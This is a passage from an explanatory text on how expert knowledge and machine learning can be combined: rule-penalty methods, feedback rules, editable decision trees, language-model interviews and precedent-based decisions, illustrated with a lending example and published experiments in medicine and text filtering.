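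If α is zero and error is measured by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, no model can beat predicting the group's average outcome for everyone. Fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction reduces this error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ÷ Var(Ŷ), where Var(Ŷ) is the variance of the expert's predictions. Predictions between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance greater than ¼, so the improvement is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)². If the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, the line is flat and the prediction stays at the group average.

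Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in a group of 148 patients, all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung every time, and the radiologists could tell some of the healthy patients from the sick ones. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, which gives the following counts:

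| | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed as sick | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| First radiologist | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Second radiologist | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Third radiologist | 7 | 34 | 41 |

Handing this group over to a radiologist would hardly reduce the number of mistakes, and the second radiologist would make more of them. The handover would mainly replace false alarms with missed diagnoses, which are often worse. The radiologists' opinions are more useful as evidence. On average, a patient in the group has a 72% chance of having the condition. If the first radiologist sees nothing wrong, the chance falls to 49%, which might justify another scan.

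Five other radiologists had decided by majority vote which patients had the condition. If radiologists share certain habits, this may have made the three in the study look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, the three saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who could also examine the patient might have had more to add.

Because the radiologists had no private information about the patients, whatever they added must have come from the images, and a better program might learn to find it too. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed which had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm based on 33 features of each photograph was 72.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. But the human guesses contained information that no model in a large class of simple decision trees could get from those features. The people could have been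 responding to anything in the photographs that the features left out.

So even when an officer passes such a test, the lender has to find out why. If officers predict repayment as well from the recorded fields alone as from the full file, the lender may need a better model. If they do worse with only the fields, officers can note which document or conversation in the full file changes their minds. When the same kind of information keeps appearing in these notes, the lender can add a field for it and stop deferring those cases.

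## Models built from human rules and data together

If the lender starts recording employers' letters today, the field will be blank in every old application, so a program trained on those applications cannot yet learn that a letter matters. The officer can write that rule in a minute, but would find the rest of the lender's policy much harder to write out. Several research groups have built systems that take some rules from people and learn the rest from data.

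### The price of dropping a human rule

Nair's method searches for one rule set in OR-of-ANDs form, using past decisions and any rules that a person has supplied. For a lender that wants rules for rejecting applications, the program looks for the rule set with the lowest total of

missed rejections + wrongful rejections + c × n × (human rules left out)

where n is the number of past applications and c is a number that the analyst chooses. The program counts a wrongful rejection once for every rule that causes it, because somebody would have to remove all of those rules to correct it. A cap limits the total number of conditions in the rule set.

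If c is 0.05 and n is 1,000, leaving out a human rule carries the same penalty as 50 errors. Suppose the officer supplies the rule "reject if the loan exceeds 90% of the property's value", but the lender has approved some such applicants in the past. The program keeps the rule if it adds 30 errors and drops it if it adds 60.

A human rule with three conditions can also push another rule out of the model because of the cap, so the errors it adds include any that the other rule would have prevented. Some judgements, such as a count of warning signs that needs thousands of conjunctions, will not fit under any sensible cap.

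The program cannot try every rule set. With 20 yes-or-no features, a conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives almost 3.5 billion possible conjunctions. Nair borrows a solution from Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei. The program starts with a few conjunctions, finds another that would improve the total, adds it, and repeats until it finds no more improvements.

People sometimes know only part of a rule. The officer may be sure that the income limit should depend on proof of future income, without knowing what should count as proof. Nair suggests using such a fragment as a template. The program then minimises

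missed rejections + wrongful rejections + c × (total distance of the chosen rules from the template)

where c is a different number from before and distance measures how little a rule resembles the template. Suppose distances run from 0 to 1 and c is 20. A rule that rejects people over the income limit who have no employer's letter might have a distance of 0.1, which costs as much as two errors. A rule about the applicant's age might have a distance of 0.9, so it would have to prevent more than 18 errors to earn its place.

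A template therefore adds a penalty to every unrelated rule, including a good one about deposits. It also does not guarantee that the program will choose a rule like the template. Nair describes this variant but reports no test of it.

### Tic-tac-toe and sepsis

Nair first tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the program had to determine whether X had won. Eight rules cover every way to win, one for each row, column and diagonal. With 5% of the data and no human rules, the program's median accuracy on new boards was 59%. With all eight rules as human input, it was 100%, and with two, four or six rules, it was between those figures.

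The perfect score follows from the set-up. The eight rules have three conditions each, which exactly meets Nair's cap of 24. They make no mistakes and leave out no human rule, so their total for mistakes and omissions is zero. Any other rule set within the cap would leave out at least one of them and be penalized. The result confirms that the software works and shows how much a complete and correct set of rules helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't show how often people have such a set.

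The machine's own rules often looked strange even when they were right. It tended to describe a winning diagonal by the absence of O's instead of the presence of X's. The two descriptions can be equivalent on a finished board, but few players would use the first.

The second test used records of 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis. The program had to predict whether each patient would be alive 30 days after admission. The human input came from the principle that doctors should not give drugs for severe sepsis before drugs for mild sepsis, because this can lead to antibiotic resistance. But the features showed only which drugs a patient had received, so the rule that Nair entered leaves out the order of treatment, which was the most important part of the doctors' knowledge. The rule predicts survival if the patient received a drug of each kind.

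Accuracy was about the same with and without the human rule, except for some gain when the cap was 25. Both versions usually did better than a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The rule sets built with human input were closer to that input, which Nair accepts is partly to be expected.

One of these rule sets, with a cap of 10, was 82.9% accurate. Its first conjunction came from the human input and predicts survival for patients who received vancomycin and metronidazole. A patient has to live long enough to receive both drugs, so receiving both could be a good predictor of survival even if the second drug did nothing. The machine added a conjunction with eight conditions, which predicts survival for certain patients over 52 who have abnormal creatinine and lactate and received norepinephrine but not furosemide or metoprolol. A doctor could easily read this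 conjunction without knowing why it should be true. Nair warns that nobody has validated the rule set clinically.

Nair supplied the human rules in both tests, taking them from a children's game and from earlier research on sepsis treatment. Neither test shows that a practitioner can state the rules they actually use.

### Rules for cases that the data lack

Some of the most useful human rules lower a model's score on old data. Suppose the regulator raises the limit on loans from 3.5 to 4 times an applicant's income, and the lender tests its updated model on 1,000 old applications. Forty of those applicants asked for between 3.5 and 4 times their income, and the lender rejected them all because of the old limit. The updated model correctly approves them under the new limit, but the test counts these 40 approvals as errors, so the model scores four percentage points lower than one that still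 used the old limit.

If the rule concerns a new kind of loan, the old files contain no relevant cases and the score does not change. Mistyping the limit for bridging loans as 40 instead of 4 would therefore give the same score as entering it correctly. Nair's program would keep either version if there was room under the cap, because a rule that covers no past cases adds no errors and dropping it carries a penalty of 50.

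So the evidence for such a rule has to come from outside the old test data. If the rule sets a legal limit, someone can compare it with the regulation. If it makes a prediction, the lender can wait for new outcomes or look for a place where the unfamiliar situation is already common.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, built a model to predict when children in intensive care could manage without a breathing tube, and tested it at a second site. A program derived 46 rules from one hospital's records. Then 25 clinicians looked at the group of children each rule described and judged whether those children were more or less likely than average to come off the tube successfully. Where the clinicians disagreed with the records, the researchers reduced the rule's influence or removed the rule.

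At the same hospital, this made no significant difference. At a second hospital, the probability that the model would rank a success above a failure rose from 79.1% to 79.9%. This small gain is slightly overstated because it comes from the best of several versions. Still, testing only at the first hospital would have suggested that the clinicians had contributed nothing.

### Correcting the output or the training data

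Nair's method has to build a new model to add a new rule. A lender that needs a rule to take effect the same day could instead correct the output of its existing model. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this with corrections that people write, called *feedback rules*.

In their example, a lender used to approve certain applicants over 30 and now wants to include those over 26. The old model knows nothing about this. When a 28-year-old applies, the system goes through these steps:

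1. The old model rejects the applicant.
2. The system finds the feedback rule that covers this person.
3. It changes the age to 31 and runs the old model again.
4. If the model now approves the application, so does the system.

If the model rejects the application again, perhaps because of missed payments, the outcome depends on a setting. Under a *soft constraint*, the second rejection stands, while under a *hard constraint* the system follows the feedback rule and approves the applicant anyway. The soft constraint is useful because the person who writes the rule only has to know about age. The second run shows whether age was the obstacle, and the old model still handles everything else.

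Daly and colleagues tested the system on four standard datasets. Soft constraints improved the model's accuracy between training rounds and usually did better than hard ones. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, since exact rules decide who wins. When the researchers trained the underlying model on only 2% of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind ordinary retraining on newly labelled cases, while hard constraints did better than retraining. This makes sense because a soft constraint queries the same poorly trained model a second time.

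These feedback rules came from a program, not a person. The program had learned from all the data, including the cases the researchers set aside for testing. A real user would not have seen those cases, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, put the human rule into the training data instead:

1. If the owner of the data allows it, the program relabels or removes old cases that contradict the rule.
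2. It creates artificial cases that satisfy the rule, by mixing the features of similar real cases.
3. It labels the artificial cases as the rule requires and retrains the model.
4. It keeps them only if the model's score improves, and then makes more.

For example, the program might use two past applicants who wanted 3.6 and 3.9 times their income to create one who wants 3.7 times, and label the new application "approve". The score combines how often the model agrees with the rule on cases the rule covers and how well it predicts all the others. This avoids part of the problem with old test data, because the 40 applicants who wanted between 3.5 and 4 times their income now count in favour of a model that approves them.

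On a breast cancer dataset and a mushroom dataset, FROTE raised this score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.009 to 0.041. Daly and colleagues' soft constraints made almost no difference, and their hard constraints lowered it by 0.150 to 0.237. Alkan and colleagues think the older system did poorly because the rules were too far from what the original model had learned.

These rules were artificial as well. A program took rules that described a model, then reversed a comparison, changed a value or borrowed a condition from another rule. Nobody believed the altered rules, but models scored higher for following them. That score is suitable after a change in the law, when the lender wants the model to comply. But an officer's rule about who will repay can be wrong, and a model that follows it perfectly will then be wrong too.

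The choice of method also matters to Declan's adviser. In Nair's rule set, the adviser can read and dispute the officer's line. In Daly and colleagues' system, the line is in a separate list, which grows with every correction and may become hard to maintain. With FROTE, the line is spread across thousands of training cases. The model will usually follow it, but nobody can point to where it does so.

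### Editing a tree with CoExplain

CoExplain keeps the human rule visible and lets a program improve it. Chen and colleagues designed it after watching the 14 students who had trouble choosing thresholds. All the students could finish a set of rules, but repeated rounds of editing often brought little improvement. One gave up on her rules after four rounds and started again. Another found that she used logic less as she concentrated more on accuracy.

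A program cannot easily improve a decision tree in small steps. Moving a cut-off from 3.50 to 3.51 usually changes no decisions, so the result doesn't show whether the cut-off moved in the right direction. CoExplain therefore translates the tree into a neural network, a set of connected numerical units that a program can adjust gradually.

Each test in the tree becomes a pair of units. For "loan ÷ income > 3.5", one unit has a value near 1 when the ratio is above the limit and near 0 when it is below, and the other does the reverse. The values change smoothly around 3.5. Further units combine them:

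p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

p OR q = min(1, p + q)

If both conditions clearly hold, p and q are both 1 and the AND unit outputs 1. If only one holds, it outputs 0. For an applicant close to both limits, p might be 0.9 and q 0.8, and the unit then outputs 0.7. Moving a threshold slightly now changes this output slightly, so the program can calculate which way to move the threshold.

The user can ask for two kinds of help. One adjusts only the tree's thresholds, and the user can lock any they are sure of. The other lets every connection in the network change, including spare units that begin at zero. The program then trains a new decision tree to imitate the changed network and displays it beside the user's own. In the trial, these trees matched their networks in about 97% of cases, so people saw a close approximation of the model that made the decisions.

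Two sliders limit how far the program may go. It minimises

errors on the data + λ₁ × (difference from the user's predictions) + λ₂ × (difference from the user's tree)

where the last term counts how many insertions, deletions and changes would turn one tree into the other. The sliders set λ₁ and λ₂. They have much the same purpose as Nair's c, except that the person who wrote the rules controls them.

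Chen and colleagues then tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university. They split each dataset into two groups that differed, such as men and women in the income data, and trained the AI on one group. A program used the other group to produce a "guideline" tree, which they gave participants as background knowledge. Fifteen people could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them on their own, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain.

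| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data that trained the AI | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Changes the participant made | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

People who edited alone made the model much less accurate on the AI's own data, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss in less than half the editing time. Both editing groups scored better on the guideline data, although the difference between the three groups varied in size by task and was not statistically significant overall. Editing also helped people understand the model. Before they saw any explanation, those who had edited the rules predicted at least 80% of its decisions correctly in every task, while those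 who had only read rules predicted at most 67%.

The high scores on the guideline data partly reflect the trial's design. Participants received the guideline tree at the start, and those who edited alone finished only about three edits away from it, so they mostly kept what a program had given them minutes earlier. The trial is good evidence that people can edit a small tree and that help with thresholds saves time, but, as in Nair's tests, the rules did not come from experts' own knowledge.

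Chen and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to teach the model the guideline by labelling cases. In a simulation on the heart disease data, the model needed 148 labelled cases to match what people had achieved with CoExplain. Labelling them at 6.6 seconds each would take about 16 minutes.

### When experts do supply the rules

Two projects give a more hopeful picture of the rules people can write. The first, *Augmenting Intelligence* (Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun, 2025), predicted which customers would leave a company. A program learned broad rules about who stays, and people contributed eight rules about who leaves, such as customers whose payments are more than 20 days late. The researchers kept the four human rules with the broadest coverage and least overlap. These concerned payments, spending, calls to customer support and monthly contracts.

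| Rules in the model | Outcome and reason both correct |
|---|---|
| Automated rules only | 75.15% |
| Automated rules and three human rules | 90.05% |
| Automated rules and four human rules | 94.00% |
| Eight human rules only | 92.90% |

The jump from 75% to 94% is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction counted as correct only if it gave the right reason as well as the right outcome, and the rules themselves determined which reason was right. A model could score well by learning to reproduce the rules, whether or not the rules explained why customers left. Four human rules also give a model fewer reasons to tell apart than eight do, which may explain the lead of 1.1 percentage points, or 22 of the 2,000 test customers.

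Krukrubo and colleagues conclude that experts should stop writing whole rule sets and become "exception handlers", but their own choice of rules suggests the opposite. The four human rules they kept describe common behaviour. They dropped the exceptions, leaving rules that covered less than 1% of departing customers to the automated system.

The second project began with equipment maintenance work with a telecom company. In *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, Nikitin and Kaski (2021) mention that, to their surprise, experts could state their rules, and that these rules improved a model's predictions and worked well on new data. They give no figures for this work, so the evidence is encouraging but anecdotal. Their measured results come from two other experiments.

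In one experiment, ten people wrote rules for separating two groups of points on a graph. In the training data, the first group was on the left and the second on the right. In the test data, which lay higher up the graph, the groups had swapped sides. A model that had learned "left means first group" was wrong about every test point. Participants saw some of its mistakes and could revise their rules. A weighted combination of the model and everyone's rules raised accuracy from 0% to 99.8%.

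The rules from seven of the ten participants each brought the model to at least 98%, but those from the other three left it at 50% or below. The model was also easy to beat because it could only separate the groups with a straight line, and no straight line fits both the old and the new points. A more flexible model might have fit both sets of points without the rules.

In the other experiment, ten people wrote 281 rules for judging whether a product review was positive. Many of the rules just checked for a word such as "funny". Nikitin and Kaski combined the rules with a model trained on film reviews, which improved accuracy for most of the 25 types of product. In the two examples the researchers highlight, the best mixture gave the rules about 15% of the weight.

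These rules were easier to write than a full account of an officer's judgement for several reasons. The maintenance experts already worked by rules of thumb, so much of the wording existed beforehand. Companies already record late payments and support calls, so the rules about them did not depend on unobserved context. Nikitin and Kaski also asked for rules about particular cases the model had got wrong, which gives a person something definite to explain. No rule had to be complete, because the model covered the cases the rules missed and could give a poor rule little weight.

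When those advantages are missing, the results can be very poor. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict unplanned medical visits and hospital stays from diaries that 214 patients kept on a phone app. They first asked an expert to write down the conditions that would lead to one. The list included "fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough" as a sign of infection. The researchers added thresholds for how severe each symptom had to be and applied the rules to the diaries. The rules predicted none of the 54 unplanned visits and stays.

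The expert may have known well what an infection looks like, but the rule requires four symptoms together, and patients chose what to report. Someone with a high fever who did not mention their joints would not match. Trojan and colleagues suspect that the thresholds were also wrong, and they do not conclude that the expert's knowledge was worthless.

Rules learned from the diaries were better, though still poor. They caught 19% of the diary entries that should have raised an alarm, and 5% of their alarms were right. But two cancer specialists who read these rules understood them and could suggest sensible changes, such as tightening a condition or ordering a blood test instead of a consultation. Seeing what was wrong with a written rule was much easier than writing one from scratch.

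Yang, Kandogan and colleagues found something similar in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (2019), with six engineers who wrote rules professionally. The engineers had to find sentences about communication between the parties in business contracts. One engineer who wrote rules from scratch achieved an F1 of 0.22. Four others with similar experience selected and edited rules that a machine had learned, and three of them did better, with the best reaching 0.55. A specialist with more than ten years' experience wrote rules from scratch and reached 0.56. A researcher whom Yang and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that writing rules from scratch is hard because "you don't necessarily know what to look for."

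The fourth engineer who edited the machine's rules scored 0.78 on the training contracts but only 0.11 on the test contracts, which came from other companies. She could see the training score as she worked, and Yang and colleagues think she may have relied on it too much. There were too few engineers for the averages to mean much, but her result shows how a machine's suggestions can mislead someone who does not know the subject well enough to reject them.

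Specialists also need a list short enough to read, because Expert Augmented Prediction systems can generate far more rules than anyone could review. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026), a program produced 3,198 rules for an intensive-care alarm and cut them to 389 before clinicians made their selection.

### When the human rule and the data disagree

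Past data can mislead in ways that more data will not fix. Digitale and colleagues recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. More records of patients treated this way would have made the model more confident in its prediction. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed less care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

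The model and the clinicians also disagreed in the breathing-tube study. One rule described children who had been on the tube for only 12 hours and were a little less sedated than average. The model ranked this group last of 46 because none of these children in the training records came off the tube successfully in the following 12 hours. The clinicians ranked it near the top. Among later patients, the success rate was about 20% at the same hospital and about 40% at the second hospital. The zero success rate in the training records was therefore a poor guide, but these figures do not prove that the clinicians were right to rank the group so high.

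Digitale and colleagues divided the gap between the clinicians' ranking and the model's by how much the clinicians' answers varied. A rule therefore lost more influence when the clinicians agreed with each other that it was wrong.

People can share a mistaken belief. The weaker bail judges, for example, trusted defendants less if they had no telephone, though the records gave them little reason to. Nair's penalty would protect a rule based on such a belief. With c at 0.05, a human rule that covers fewer than 5% of past cases can never add enough errors to outweigh the penalty for dropping it. If a lender's model predicts missed repayments, and an officer's rule rejects everyone from one small neighbourhood, the rule could stay in the model even if every past borrower from there had repaid. More data would not change this, because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of cases. Only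 the cap on length could force the rule out.

A smaller c would solve that problem, but the model would then follow the data instead of the officer in rare cases that the files describe badly. The lender could try several values of c and keep the most accurate, but a rule that reflects a new law lowers accuracy on old files, so this test would count against it. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* estimates a separate weight for each rule from the expert's decisions. The weight shows how firmly the expert follows the rule, which is useful for imitating the expert but is not evidence that the rule is sound.

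In most of these systems, whoever chooses a number or a setting settles the conflict, and that is usually an analyst. CoExplain lets the user decide, but users may give in to the program. One participant wanted house prices to depend on a building's age, and the program kept removing that factor. "Maybe I should just follow the AI and see," he concluded. Overall, participants accepted about 90% of the program's edits. When two experts write conflicting feedback rules, Alkan and colleagues suggest excluding the cases where the rules overlap, mixing the two answers, or asking the experts to agree. A program can do the first two, but neither resolves the experts' disagreement.

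A lender could sort its rules before choosing any numbers. Legal limits should be hard constraints, which Nair's method also allows, and old files should never remove them, however many there are. Managers should decide and answer for rules that express what the lender wants, such as giving carers a second chance. An officer's belief about who will repay is a prediction, so repayment records should be able to overrule it. To test such a rule, the program could list the past applicants whose repayment records contradict it. If the officer reads those 40 or 60 files and finds that most of the borrowers had a guarantor, the rule needs another condition, but if the officer finds nothing that sets them apart, the rule is probably wrong.

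## Examples, questions and plain-language instructions in place of formal conditions

Unlike rules for Nair's program or CoExplain, such as "loan ÷ income > 3.5", instructions for a language model don't have to refer to recorded fields. The officer can type "reject loans over 3.5 times income unless the income is about to recover", attach Declan's file and get a decision. The lender could also give the model old decisions as examples, or let it interview the officer and write the instructions itself.

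### What plain language makes easier

Plain-language instructions don't need a strict logical form. A doctor can ask for "at least 10 of these 20 signs" without listing every combination, and an analyst who wants reports of attacks on organisations can simply ask for them. Plain-language instructions also depend less on a fixed set of features. If someone has scanned the letter from Declan's employer into his file, the model can read it even though the lender never created a field for it.

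*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) illustrates how a looser feature space helps with text. Suppose a diner writes that they have eaten at a restaurant three times and won't go back. The review contains no obviously negative word for a rule to match. But a language model given the review may well complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is…" with "terrible", and a rule can use that word as a feature.

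The researchers had a program generate rules for six tasks, such as spotting spam and judging reviews, and then trained classifiers on those rules. The average F1 was 0.646 when the rules could use only words and short phrases, and 0.775 when they could also use a language model's suggestions and some grammatical features. Rules that experts had written for earlier research reached 0.768. A large part of the word-based rules' weakness therefore came from limiting them to words and short phrases.

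The officer's sentence also leaves out a criterion, because the officer rejected Conor over a temporary job and the sentence does not mention temporary jobs. If Declan told the officer by telephone about his return to work and nobody made a note, no model can find it in the file. And two careful readers could disagree about whether the income of a builder with a few new orders is "about to recover".

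These gaps can also be harder to notice than with formal conditions. A clerk who has to turn the sentence into conditions will soon ask what counts as recovery, because the rule cannot run without an answer. But a language model produces a decision anyway, and the officer may never learn which meaning it used.

### Labelling cases or judging rules

An expert who cannot phrase a rule can still judge cases, but each label covers only one case. Karamanolakis and colleagues asked how experts should divide limited time between labelling cases and judging rules. Their program, INTERVAL, starts with 20 labelled cases in each category and repeats these steps:

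1. It trains a classifier on the labelled cases and any rules that the expert has approved.
2. It picks a case about which the classifier is uncertain, and the expert labels it.
3. It looks for a rule that fits this case and gives the same label.
4. The expert approves or rejects the rule.
5. An approved rule then labels all the other cases that it covers.

In one example, a news article quotes India's prime minister on the "international environment", and the expert labels it world news. The program proposes three rules for recognising world news: the article contains "prime minister", it is about politics, or it contains "international". The expert approves the first two and rejects the last, because business news often contains the same word.

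The table shows the average F1 across the six tasks by the number of questions the expert answered. In the bottom row, roughly half the questions were about rules.

| Questions answered | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases only | 0.684 | 0.739 | 0.761 | 0.799 |
| Cases and rules | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.828 | 0.862 |

Ten questions of each kind were worth about as much as 100 labelled cases. Judging a rule probably takes longer than judging a case, so Karamanolakis and colleagues also calculated how much longer it could take before the mixture lost its advantage. The limit averaged 5.2 times as long, ranging from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for restaurant and business reviews. If judging a rule took nine times as long, a person could judge only ten reviews and ten rules in the time needed to label 100 reviews, but the classifier would be just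 as good.

The study also compared rules that cover many cases with rules that are usually right. *Coverage* is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Karamanolakis and colleagues predicted a classifier's F1 from the precision and coverage of the rules that trained it, using

precision^w × coverage^(1 − w)

and chose the w that predicted best. For spam in YouTube comments, w was 0.8. Rules with a precision of 95% and a coverage of 30% then get a score of 0.75, while rules with a precision of 75% and twice the coverage get 0.72. Precision had the larger weight in all six tasks. The people who built comment filters had mostly tried to widen their coverage instead.

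However, no human expert took part. A program approved a rule if the rule gave the right label often enough, checking it against the correct labels of all the cases it covered, which numbered at least 100. A loan officer judging the rule "applicants with temporary jobs don't repay" has only memory to go on. The program also proposed the rules, so the results don't show that writing rules is a good use of an expert's time. They suggest that a lender should show the officer candidate rules alongside the files and check the approved ones against repayment records.

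### Letting a model ask the questions

A language model can also draw out criteria by asking about particular cases. Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, built a system that does this and tested it with 30 people who wanted to separate important emails from unimportant ones. It works as follows:

1. The user states the purpose and describes each category in a few words.
2. The model reads one of the user's emails and asks about it, for instance whether messages about health are important. The user answers three questions about each email.
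3. The model predicts the category and gives a reason. The user enters the right category and corrects the reason if necessary.
4. The model rewrites the descriptions of the categories to take account of the answers, then moves on to the next email.

After ten emails, the user had two written descriptions, which a second model used to sort new messages. Bohra and colleagues tested the descriptions on ten more emails from each person and compared them with other ways of using that person's input.

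| What the model received | Correct decisions on 300 emails |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 200 (66.7%) |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 213 (71.0%) |
| The same, plus labelled examples | 224 (74.7%) |
| The same, plus the user's reasons for the labels | 224 (74.7%) |
| The same, plus the questions and answers | 230 (76.7%) |
| Descriptions rewritten during the interview | 270 (90.0%) |

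Only 36% of the users' emails were important, so a program that marked everything as unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. Sorting by the users' own descriptions was hardly more accurate. The answers helped little as a raw transcript, but much more once the model had condensed them into criteria. The 2023 version of GPT-4 did the sorting. Current models handle long texts far better, so the gap in accuracy between transcript and criteria may have shrunk.

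What the users learned about themselves is less likely to go out of date. One said the questions reminded them of kinds of email they had forgotten to mention, and all of them thought the final descriptions were more accurate than their own. Like the surgeons prompted by an interviewer, they evidently had criteria they could put into words once something reminded them.

The comparison may overstate the interview's benefit, because users labelled the test emails after the interview. Suppose a user starts out ignoring appointments and then decides, while answering a question, that all appointments are important. The user's later labels will match the rewritten description better than the first one, even though the first was accurate when the user wrote it.

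The model can also generalize wrongly from the cases it asks about. In a second experiment, Bohra and colleagues used the system to sort the abstracts of scientific papers into 11 topics. It was 74.8% accurate with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, but only 63.2% accurate with those written by the more capable GPT-4, because they were longer and too closely tied to the papers in the interview. A model that had interviewed the officer about Declan might write an exception for people who care for a parent, when the officer meant anyone whose reduced hours are about to end. The officer would need to read the write-up with other applicants in mind.

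*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 388 people, again using a 2023 version of GPT-4. The topics were which news articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some participants spent up to five minutes writing instructions. Others spent five minutes with the model, which asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for them to judge. For news articles, other groups only labelled existing examples.

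Everyone then answered the same test questions, and the model estimated how likely each person was to answer yes. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person answered yes and 0.2 when the person answered no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score rose above its level before the model knew anything about the person, and gave more credit to methods that raised it early.

Open-ended questions did better than written instructions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for stealing bread. For articles, they also did better than labelled examples. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Their answers to the test questions were also much like those of people who had written instructions, which is some evidence that the interviews did not lead people to adopt new criteria. But the comparison is between group averages,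 which would hide changes in opposite directions.

In the paper's 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues describe a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant probably listed the endings that came to mind. A single question about a university address would have shown that the rule was incomplete, but asking for a more careful rule might not have.

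The interviewer has to find that question, and early models were not good at it. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, therefore used a statistical method to choose each question and a language model to word it. Suppose four policies still fit everything the officer has said. A question with the same answer under all four eliminates none of them, while one that splits them two against two will eliminate half. The method needs a defined set of features to compare the policies, so it brings back the fixed feature space, although the language model now proposes the features. Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, instead improved the language model's own sequence of questions, and scored 9.32% better than earlier methods on standard tests.

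### Revising instructions after mistakes

Forgotten criteria also come to light when instructions go wrong in use. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, built a system that helps people revise their instructions for filtering comments. It divides the instructions into a general description, a list of things to catch and a list of things to leave alone, and adds four examples. The process has these steps:

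1. The user describes the unwanted or interesting comments and labels 20 of them. The program runs the language model on every comment five times, and prefers to show the user the ones on which its answers vary.
2. The program collects the filter's mistakes and groups them by their likely cause.
3. The user picks one of these groups, or a single mistake that matters to them. For a single mistake, the program drafts a reason why the decision was wrong, and the user can correct the draft.
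4. The program suggests small changes, each of which adds or edits one item on a list, and tests them on the labelled comments.
5. The user chooses one of the changes.

In a laboratory test, 16 students each labelled 200 comments and revised a filter three times in this way. They also saw the result of an automatic method, which started from the same filter and revised it using only their labels. All 16 preferred to revise the filter themselves. They found their own changes easier to understand and thought their filters performed better.

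The measurements did not support the last of these opinions. The filters people had steered averaged 72% precision and 60% recall, compared with 73% and 60% for the automatic method. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have corrected the mistakes that mattered most to them, which a test on 100 comments could miss, or that their own effort made them think better of the result. A few memorable successes could have had the same effect. An officer's satisfaction with a set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that the instructions match the officer's decisions.

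While revising, one participant realised that an earlier label was wrong and changed it. The automatic method could not detect the error and kept optimising for the old label. As in the earlier filter experiment, a test based on the first labels would not count this change as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues then gave the system to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, some to remove comments and others to find interesting ones. One creator, who covers natural disasters, could catch comments that pushed conspiracy theories, which YouTube's own tools could not do. Creators wanted precise control over filters that removed comments, but preferred an easy method for finding comments to read.

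The same creator thought he knew which comments he wanted to catch until he had to sort actual comments and realised that his preferences were not very clearly formed. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2026), in *DARE*, call a decision *ill-defined* if its objectives, options or criteria may still be taking shape while people are deciding. A better language model cannot infer a criterion that its user has not yet settled. It can only supply cases that help the user settle it. The developers who graded AI output changed their criteria, which suggests that the choice of cases will affect the result.

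Filters that needed facts from outside the comment performed poorly. One creator wanted to remove comments that had nothing to do with the video, but the system had no information about the video. Another wanted to catch only personal attacks aimed at her, but her filter caught two commenters insulting each other. The creators had stated both criteria clearly, so rewording the instructions would achieve little. A model could have applied them with a description of the video and the rest of the conversation.

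### Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Courts often settle an unclear case by comparing it with earlier ones, and a lender could do the same without ever defining "recover". Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this into a procedure for people and for language models:

1. A program finds the earlier cases whose wording is closest in meaning to the new case.
2. A person or a model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
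3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

Suppose Ruth applies to borrow 3.9 times her past income. She has a permanent job and a letter that confirms a higher salary. The program finds the files of Declan, Aoife and Conor. The officer marks Declan's as a precedent and sets aside Aoife's because she had no letter and Conor's because his job was temporary. The lender approved Declan, so it approves Ruth. The officer only has to recognise which file is relevant, whereas ripple-down rules depend on similar comparisons but also require the expert to name the difference.

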